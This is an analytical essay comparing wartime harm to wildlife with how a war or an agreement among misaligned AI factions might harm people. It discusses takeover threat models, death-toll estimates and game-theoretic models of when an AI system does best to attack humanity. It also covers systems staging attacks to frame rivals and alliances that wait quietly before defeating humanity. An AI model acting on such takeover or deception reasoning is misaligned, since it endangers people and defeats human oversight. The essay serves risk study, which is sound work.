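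Gorongosa's animals recovered mostly by breeding, since the park brought in only 465 from elsewhere. But they needed protection. The recovery sped up after 2004, when an American charity, the Carr Foundation, began to run the park jointly with the government. In 2015 and 2016 rangers confiscated more than 12,000 snares. Humans recovering from a war between AI factions might have no wealthy outsider to pay for similar protection.

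### How wars kill animals

Gaynor and colleagues reviewed 144 case studies from around the world and found 24 ways in which war was thought to have affected wildlife. The table lists eight of them.

| Effect of war | Case studies that mention it |
|---|---|
| Governments enforce hunting and park rules less | 67 |
| Displaced people take wood and other resources | 42 |
| People avoid dangerous areas, which helps wildlife | 35 |
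| Displaced people kill animals for food | 34 |
| Mines, bombs and chemicals kill animals | 30 |
| Fighters eat wildlife | 27 |
| Armies damage habitat as a tactic | 23 |
| Ivory and other animal products pay for the war | 19 |

Several of these effects often occur together. In Congo's Okapi Reserve, attacks drove out the guards, and poachers then killed elephants for ivory and meat. *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* adds that Virunga lost 300 square kilometers of forest when refugees, most of whom presumably needed firewood, arrived after the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

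The table shows how often researchers mentioned an effect, not how many animals it killed. Gaynor and colleagues included anecdotes, and few of the studies tested cause and effect. The collapse of protection also isn't always to blame. One study of Garamba found that hunting for meat increased during a war even though rangers kept up their patrols throughout it.

In the Middle East, direct destruction was the most common problem, and 11 of the 17 case studies mentioned mines, bombs or chemicals. Half of the cases involved wars between states, which tended to be shorter and to use more destructive tactics than the long civil wars in Africa. A war between AI factions might well be more like the wars between states, and weapons would then cause a larger share of the harm than the African evidence suggests.

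### A sprayed forest and a drained reservoir

Armies also destroy habitat on purpose. From 1962 to 1971 the US military sprayed more than 70 million liters of herbicide, much of it Agent Orange, from aircraft over South Vietnam. It wanted to expose enemy troops and destroy their crops. The spraying killed large areas of forest, including coastal mangroves that were slow to grow back.

The animals in these forests lost their homes because enemy soldiers could hide there, though the Americans had nothing against the animals. People would be in a similar position if an AI faction demolished a city's offices because a rival's software might be running in them.

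On 6 June 2023 the Kakhovka Dam in southern Ukraine collapsed and emptied one of Europe's largest reservoirs. Russia and Ukraine blame each other. According to The Spokesman-Review, Western intelligence assessments and several independent investigations point to Russia. The flood also killed at least 84 people, by one count.

*Environmental effects of the Kakhovka Dam destruction by warfare in Ukraine* (Shumilova, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2025) used fieldwork, satellite images and a computer model of the flood to estimate the ecological damage. The reservoir lost about 80% of its living matter. Downstream, the flood probably killed 20% to 30% of the rodents on the floodplain. It came just after the fish had spawned, so it most likely killed nearly all of that year's young fish. Polluted fresh water then spread into the Black Sea, where mussel numbers fell by as much as half in some places.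 Many of these figures are calculations, because the fighting kept researchers away.

The receding water left willow and poplar seeds in the damp cracks of the reservoir bed, and by mid-August vegetation covered 18% of it. Wild pigs had moved in by the following spring. Shumilova and colleagues expect the area to reach 80% of the condition of an undammed river within five years. UNCG's *Destruction of the Kakhovka Reservoir* (2025) also presents early evidence of recovery. But the exposed mud holds about 83,000 tonnes of toxic heavy metals, which rain and spring floods can wash into the river.

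### Where animals gained from war

War can help animals if it keeps people away from them. The best-known case is the Korean Demilitarized Zone, a strip about 250 kilometers long and 4 kilometers wide that has separated North and South Korea since 1953. Almost nobody can farm, build or hunt there. It is home to white-naped cranes, Asiatic black bears and the goral, a rare relative of the goat. *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa* points out that scattered land mines can also create refuges by keeping hunters and settlers out.

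Fish stocks in the North Sea grew during both world wars. Mines and submarines made fishing dangerous, and navies took over many of the trawlers. When the boats returned, they caught far more fish per day than before, and the fish were older and larger. Heavy fishing then reversed most of this growth within a few years. Fish may have benefited similarly during Sierra Leone's civil war, though Gaynor and colleagues add that the fishermen there lost their livelihoods.

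A refuge for one species can harm others. In Zimbabwe in the 1970s, fear of the fighting kept poachers away and elephant herds grew, but the elephants then destroyed woodland that other animals needed.

Such gains seem less common than losses. In the review by Gaynor and colleagues, at least one harmful effect appeared in 94% of the case studies, and at least one helpful effect appeared in 33%.

### How well the comparison fits

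The comparison assumes that AI factions would treat people roughly as armies treat wildlife. This seems reasonable for indifferent factions, but armies hunted animals mainly because soldiers were hungry or wanted something to sell, and AI systems don't need food. The closest equivalent to hunting would be taking people's fuel, electricity or land. People would suffer less than Gorongosa's buffalo did if the factions could get these resources more easily elsewhere.

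The wildlife model also assumes that bystanders depend on protection that a war can remove, which fits people very well. An elephant needs a few rangers to keep poachers away, whereas people in a city need police, hospitals, water engineers and a government that can pay them. A faction might destroy all of this without targeting it, for instance by cutting the power.

Much of the harm to animals came from people whom the war had made desperate. The equivalent in an AI war would be desperate people harming one another. Millions might flee a region without electricity and use up the food and medicine in a neighboring region, or fight the people there for those supplies. Precise weapons would do little to prevent this.

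People who work for a faction fit the comparison with wildlife less well. Like the porters in East Africa, they would be closer to the horses that armies used in the First World War, about eight million of which died.

### Whether war could delay the machines' expansion

The main danger to many animals is the farms, roads and towns that spread in peacetime. People might face a similar danger from AI systems whose industry expands onto land where people live. A war between AI factions could then help people, as the world wars helped fish, by keeping the factions too busy to expand.

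A war among AI factions might slow industrial expansion by destroying factories and by diverting spending from new factories to weapons. But if industry grows quickly, the delay from destroying it is short. If the number of factories doubles every year, a war that destroys half of them delays the expansion by one year. A ten-year delay would require destroying all but about one in a thousand, and people would be unlikely to escape such a war unharmed.

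Tropical forests also disappeared two to four times as fast in places with conflict as in peaceful ones between 1992 and 2015, according to an analysis that Daskin and Pringle cite. The analysis did not account for how many people lived in each place or how easy it was to reach, so war may not have caused the whole difference.

Colombia shows both effects. During its civil war, armed groups required people to leave up to 30% of the forest standing, partly to hide their own positions. Some abandoned farms turned back into forest. But ranchers, miners and coca growers cleared other areas, and the country's forest cover shrank overall. After the 2016 peace agreement, fires in protected areas that rebels had controlled rose by 600% between 2017 and 2018.

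If AI factions followed this pattern, a war would protect a few places while the factions expanded elsewhere, and the protection would end when they made peace. Protection might last longer under a truce like Korea's, where both sides have kept armies facing each other for more than 70 years. Cranes do well between those armies because they need nothing from outside, but a city there would need food and electricity, and the factions might block both.

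Even a short delay could be valuable if people used it to regain control of some AI systems or to build their own defenses, options that animals don't have.

### What people can do that animals can't

People can see a war coming, store food and leave. They can offer a faction their labor, or promise not to help its rival. They can also repair what a war destroys, as Ukrainian engineers have repeatedly done with their power grid. These abilities should make people safer than wildlife in a war of the same size, as long as the factions leave them somewhere to go and the means to make repairs.

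But human populations recover slowly. Waterbuck in Gorongosa increased at least tenfold within about 25 years of the war. Few human populations have ever grown by more than 4% a year without immigration, and even at that rate a population would take 18 years to double. Ecologists can also reasonably call a park restored once its herds are back, even though most of the original animals were shot. If 90% of humanity died and the population eventually returned to its old size, few people would call that a recovery.

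Most people also depend on equipment that doesn't grow back. The Kakhovka reservoir irrigated 500,000 hectares of farmland and supplied 85% of Crimea's water. Willows were growing on its bed within weeks of the dam's destruction, but the farmers need a new dam or another source of water, and nobody is likely to rebuild the dam while the war continues.

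## Whether conflict among AI systems is worse for people than cooperation among them

Both war and peace between misaligned AI factions could kill a great many people. Two factions that stop fighting over a city might agree to divide it without needing the inhabitants' consent. Some researchers hope that rival systems would keep one another in check. Others expect the rivals to harm people as a side effect of fighting, or to make peace at people's expense.

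### The same systems at war and in agreement

A fair comparison of conflict and cooperation assumes that the AI systems are equally numerous, capable and misaligned in both cases. In one case they fight, and in the other they reach an agreement and keep it. Comparing a war between misaligned systems with cooperation between aligned ones would show only that aligned systems are better.

People can die during the struggle for power or later, under whoever rules. If a share d of people dies in the struggle and a share h of the survivors dies afterwards, the share still alive at the end is

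(1 − d) × (1 − h)

The numbers in the table are made up, except for Redwood Research's estimate that industrial expansion after a takeover would kill about 30% of people on average. Some people die in the struggle even if the AI systems agree with each other, because the systems still have to take power from humans.

| Case | Killed in the struggle | Survivors who die afterwards | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
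| Agreement, then misaligned rule | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| War, then misaligned rule | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| War, then an even chance that people regain control | 30% | 15% | 40.5% |
| War, then misaligned rulers who keep racing each other | 30% | 50% | 65% |

In the second row, war makes a takeover worse for people because more of them die in the fighting, and the winner then treats the survivors just as the allied systems would have.

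War can be better for people than agreement only if it improves what comes afterwards. Agreement leaves 63% of people alive. If 70% survive the war and a share h of those survivors die afterwards, war matches agreement when 0.7 × (1 − h) = 0.63, which gives h = 10%. If nobody dies when people regain control, the war would have to cut the chance of misaligned rule from certainty to one in three. It might do this by damaging the AI systems so badly that people can switch off what is left. Or a faction that needs help might offer people an alliance and keep its word after winning. If the war itself kills more than 37% of people, it leaves fewer alive than agreement would, whatever happens later.

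The break-even point depends heavily on how deadly misaligned rule would be. If it killed 95% of survivors instead of 30%, war would only have to lower the chance of misaligned rule from 100% to about 98.5% to break even. So someone who thinks misaligned rule would kill nearly everyone has more reason to gamble on a war than someone who expects most people to survive.

Deaths are also an incomplete measure. People who survived under misaligned rulers might never govern themselves again, so a war that gave them a real chance of self-government could be worth more than the table suggests.

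### Rivalry, arms races and total war

People who argue about "conflict" between AI systems often mean different things by it. In a limited rivalry, factions compete for customers, computing capacity or allies, and may report one another's misdeeds, but they don't attack what their rivals need to survive. In an arms race, they put resources into weapons. In a total war, each tries to destroy or disarm the others by any means available.

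These could affect people very differently, as another set of made-up numbers illustrates.

| Relations between the systems | Killed in the struggle | Survivors who die afterwards | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited rivalry | 10% | 20% | 28% |
| Agreement | 10% | 30% | 37% |
| Arms race that never becomes a war | 15% | 40% | 49% |
| Total war | 30% | 30% | 51% |

Limited rivalry is best for people because AI factions that compete for human allies have a reason to treat people well. An arms race is particularly bad for people because it takes the resources they live on, as a war would, but leaves every faction stronger instead of weaker.

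Limited rivalry may escalate into total war. If the chance of that is p, expected deaths are 28% + 23% × p, which equals the toll under agreement when p is about 39%. People who accept every number in the table should therefore prefer agreement if they think the chance of escalation is higher than that, and limited rivalry if they think it is lower.

*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that competition among many AI systems is probably safer for people than rule by one. A lone ruler could exterminate humanity whenever it liked. If several systems held power and one attempted this, others might resist because they expected the attacker to gain more from the extermination than they would. The paper grants that the worst case is much the same either way, because people could lose their civilization to many systems as easily as to one.

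Limited rivalry among AI systems protects people only from attacks that would give one system an advantage over another. A system has a reason to stop its rival from seizing a country's power stations, but much less reason to stop a famine that hurts neither of them.

### One power or several

How many AI systems hold power is a separate question from whether they cooperate. Several systems may share the world peacefully, or they might fight a war that leaves only one. Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that the central danger is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether to one system or to many. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) distinguishes a world with a few AI systems in rough balance from one with almost infinitely many. A few large powers could presumably make a deal more easily than millions of small ones.

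Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make the best-known case that people would be better off with several powerful AI systems than with one. They suppose that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak up for people. Even if few systems are aligned, people might gain some influence by joining a coalition, as small countries do.

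This is why they tentatively prefer several powers to one, though they concede that gambling once on a single ruler might be better if long wars were likely enough.

The example assumes that each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is aligned is then 41% with five systems and 88% with twenty. But developers use similar training methods and copy one another's successes, so a mistake in one system may well appear in the rest. If all the systems shared the same flaws, the chance would stay at 10% even with twenty systems.

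How much the aligned tenth helps people also depends on whether the systems fight or bargain. If equally strong systems fight a war that only one can win, an aligned system wins one time in ten. Those odds are no better than the gamble on a single ruler, and people also suffer the war. If the systems bargain according to their strength, the aligned ones get a tenth of everything, which is far more than they need to keep people alive. The example is therefore a good argument for having several powers that make agreements, provided some of them are aligned, but it gives little support for having several powers that fight.

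Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the 10% figure. In *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they agree that people might get a tenth of the universe if developers could make one system in ten good. But they think developers are nowhere near being able to do that, in which case having a thousand systems with different strange goals would not help. This objection is decisive if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the difficulty of alignment, which is a much larger dispute.

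Most of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's paper is about whether several powers would survive at all. In their simplest model, the leading system wins outright if it can attack before the next one has a defense ready. That happens when

attack time < lag + defense time

where the lag is how far the second system is behind. If the second system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to build a defense, an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late, and both survive. If it is 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, the leader wins.

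Cyber attacks may favor the leading AI system at first. If attacker and defender each have time to find only one flaw in a large program, the defender will probably repair a different flaw from the one the attacker uses. With much more effort, the defender can find nearly all the flaws. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore support tools that find and repair flaws automatically, which would help weaker AI systems survive and also protect people.

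They are less sure about encouraging more AI projects. More projects would shorten the lag between one system and the next, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous systems, or to catch any that are built anyway.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume in their models that AI systems don't avoid a fight by bargaining, because the weaker one couldn't trust the stronger one to keep its word. This assumption counts against the hope that people could join a coalition, because AI systems that can't keep promises to one another probably won't keep them to people either. The two authors also consider dropping the assumption, and expect that successful bargaining would make it more likely that several powers survive.

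### Many AI systems in a hurry

The forum writer titotal also thinks rivalry could save people, but for a different reason. In titotal's view, misaligned systems with unlimited goals would be mortal enemies of one another as well as of humanity. Because developers would keep releasing new rivals, a system planning a takeover would have to hurry.

In titotal's model, an AI system's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of competing AI systems, including itself. Waiting improves its chance against humanity but brings more rivals. The table shows two cases that both start with one system and a 1% chance of takeover. In one, the chance of takeover doubles each year until it reaches 100%, and the number of systems grows by half each year. In the other, the growth rates are reversed.

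| Years waited | Victory if the chance of takeover grows faster | Victory if the number of systems grows faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.1% |

If the chance of takeover grows faster than the number of systems, the system does best to wait nearly seven years and then attack at full strength. If the number of systems grows faster, its chances get worse over time, so it should attack at once even though it will almost certainly fail. titotal thinks the second case is more likely, because taking over the world is very hard and early systems will be full of bugs. People would then see repeated failed attacks, and systems informing on their rivals, long before any system was strong enough to win.

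Whenever one system came close to winning, the others might join with people to bring it down. A system might also stage an attack that killed a few hundred or a few thousand people and let a rival take the blame, so that governments would stop new systems from being built. In titotal's view, the worst case for people is probably an alliance in which misaligned systems pool their knowledge, wait quietly, and fight one another only after defeating humanity.

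Early failures would be useful only if people responded to them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and AI companies went on to release stronger models. A deadlier attack might provoke a much stronger response, but titotal accepts that it could kill an enormous number of people. The chance that an attack succeeds also grows with the number of attempts. If a hundred systems each attacked with an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded.

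The model also assumes that the systems fight until one wins. But dividing the prize by the number of systems describes a peaceful split about as well as a war, since ten equal systems that agreed to share it would each get a tenth. New systems would reduce each member's share in an alliance too, so the pressure to act before more arrive doesn't by itself make the systems fight one another.

titotal doubts that such alliances would last, and uses a table of payoffs to explain why. Each cell gives the payoff to the first system and then to the second.

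| | Second system attacks | Second system waits |
|---|---|---|
| First system attacks | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| First system waits | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

titotal calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off than if neither had. The numbers do fit. A system whose rival waits gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting, and one whose rival attacks gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting.

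But betraying a peaceful partner gains only one point. If the attacker lost two points in damaged equipment, it would get 49, and waiting would be the better response to a partner that waits. Attacking would still be the better response to an attack, so the alliance would depend on each system trusting the other not to attack. These payoffs give fairly weak support to the claim that alliances would be highly unstable. Readers of titotal's essay also replied that two systems might adopt a compromise goal and split the universe between them.

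If the payoffs are percentage chances of final victory, the table also shows how a fight could help people. When both systems wait, one of them is sure to win. When both attack, each has a 20% chance of winning, which leaves a 60% chance that neither does. If people regained control whenever neither system won, the war would kill about 38% of people, compared with 37% under agreement, using the made-up death tolls from the first table. However, a third AI system might well take control in some of those cases.

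### Agreements that leave people out

Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable AI systems to avoid the losses that come from fighting one another. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, they call it a hard question whether one system will dominate. If several powerful systems emerge, they may be able to inspect one another's minds for dishonesty, or redesign themselves to make this easier. They might also jointly build a successor that serves all their goals. People couldn't take part in such deals because they couldn't tell a trustworthy design from one that would cheat them.

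Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI system could take what people own and still be a reliable partner to other systems, just as nobody thinks worse of a farmer for taking eggs from a hen. They are replying to some people's hope that AI systems would respect human property because they would need property rights among themselves. Two AI systems dividing the world would also have no reason to treat most of it as belonging to people who couldn't defend it.

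Coordination may be harder than this suggests. Rival companies keep their models' code secret, and a system that lets an enemy inspect its internal workings may reveal how to attack it. According to a reply under Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI systems would face the same incentives to cheat that make coordination hard for people. The evidence so far is mixed. Language model agents have formed a price cartel within a few rounds and called truces, but have also sabotaged one another for hours.

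Another reply to Soares's essay argues that AI systems could be fierce rivals and still jointly take power from people, as the colonial powers did from the peoples they conquered. During the scramble for Africa, for example, governments that distrusted one another agreed at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 on rules for claiming African land, and no African government took part. Around the same time, they recognized the Belgian king Leopold II's claim to the Congo, where his agents forced people to collect rubber. Estimates of the resulting deaths from violence, hunger and disease range from about one million to more than ten million, a toll comparable to that of a major war, although the great powers were at peace with one another.

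Rivalry between outside powers helped some peoples. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, of northeastern America stayed out of most of the wars between Britain and France after 1701 and traded with both. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border.

Rivalry between Britain and France protected Siam and the Native nations of North America only for a time. After France lost Canada, British officials cut the gifts they had used to keep Native nations friendly. Siam had to give up large territories to both empires. The protection worked best while the rivalry stayed limited and the people in the middle had something to offer. Both peoples could also negotiate with the empires as near equals, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligent systems would see people as little more than statues.

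### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths from AI takeover, guesses that if misaligned systems took over, about 50% of people would die in expectation. That is an average over possible outcomes, from almost no deaths to extinction. He puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the total is

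0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

Greenblatt attributes the largest part of the extinction risk, about 15 percentage points, to industrial expansion. Even if industry didn't wipe people out, the takeover itself might kill 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance that the systems cause extinction because they want to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them.

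These figures average over war and agreement, so they don't directly compare the two. But some of Greenblatt's reasons suggest that conflict would raise the death toll. Weaker systems would probably kill more people during a takeover, because they would be less sure of winning otherwise. And with many rogue systems, it is more likely that at least one would benefit from killing huge numbers of people, for example with a pandemic. If each of ten systems independently had a 5% chance of benefiting from this, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one did. On the other hand, a system with rivals might have more need of human allies for a while, which would give it a reason to kill fewer people.

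In a reply to Soares's essay, Paul Christiano calls war between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. The reasoning is the same as for an industrial race, where a system that delays even briefly can lose much of what it is competing for. On this view, if misaligned systems cared about people even slightly, agreement among them would save many lives.

Soares replied that he didn't expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thinks one system could gain a decisive advantage quickly. A short war would give the systems less time to take what people need. But Soares also expects a system with no interest in people to kill them anyway, for their resources or to stop them from building a rival. If so, it makes little difference to people whether the systems fight first.

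Much of the disagreement about the death toll is about whether misaligned systems would care about people at all. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. A reader of Redwood Research's notes put the chance at 10% to 15% at most, mostly because the systems might one day want to trade with aliens who liked humans. If that reader is right, far more people would die after a takeover than Greenblatt expects.

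Another commenter estimated that about 89% of people would die in expectation, partly because outcomes between everyone surviving and everyone dying are rare. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. An AI system is similarly unlikely to be powerful and ruthless enough to kill half of humanity but not the rest. People who saw the oceans heating up would also fight back, which would give the system a reason to kill them. This argument seems plausible for one ruler with complete control, but less convincing for a war among several factions, in which different regions could have very different fates.

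Other people expect fewer deaths. Greenblatt says he wrote the notes partly because someone else's estimates seemed much too low. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AI systems trained on human culture may learn to respect other beings' boundaries and leave people alone, even without caring about them in particular. Another commenter first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and later lowered it to about 20%, but none of these numbers comes from data.

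### Suffering and cooperation

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk see the suffering that threats between AI systems could cause as the main danger of conflict. Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a catastrophic bargaining failure between AI systems is an existential risk of its own, and that aligning each system wouldn't be enough to prevent it.

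The possibility of suffering worse than death can overturn a comparison based on deaths. Suppose war brings a 1% chance of suffering that someone considers 100 times as bad as the death of everyone alive. In expectation, this is as bad as everyone dying for certain, so for that person no improvement in people's chances of regaining control could justify the war. But both numbers are guesses, and different guesses could reverse the answer. A 0.01% chance would add only as much expected harm as 1% of people dying.

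Agreement among AI systems could also lead to suffering. Misaligned systems might divide the world and leave part of it to a cruel one. That seems less likely than threats between enemies, since few goals would lead an AI system to want suffering for its own sake.

The Center on Long-Term Risk considers making AI systems more cooperative one of the most promising ways to reduce these risks, and thinks almost everyone concerned about the long-term future should welcome it. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument suggests a serious objection. Tools that let two systems check each other's honesty could prevent a war, but could also help the systems form the kind of alliance titotal fears most. Cooperation helps people more reliably if at least one of the systems is aligned, or if people can take part in the agreement.

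The research might also turn out to be unnecessary, because advanced systems may avoid conflict on their own, since it would harm them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* notes that such work matters only if they won't always do so.

Some proposed work avoids most of this dilemma. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests choosing training environments that don't encourage spite, a willingness to harm others even when doing so also harms oneself. Less spiteful systems might still find it somewhat easier to form an alliance against people, but they would be no better at hiding a plot or checking a partner's promises. They would also have less reason to hurt anyone, whether or not they fought each other.
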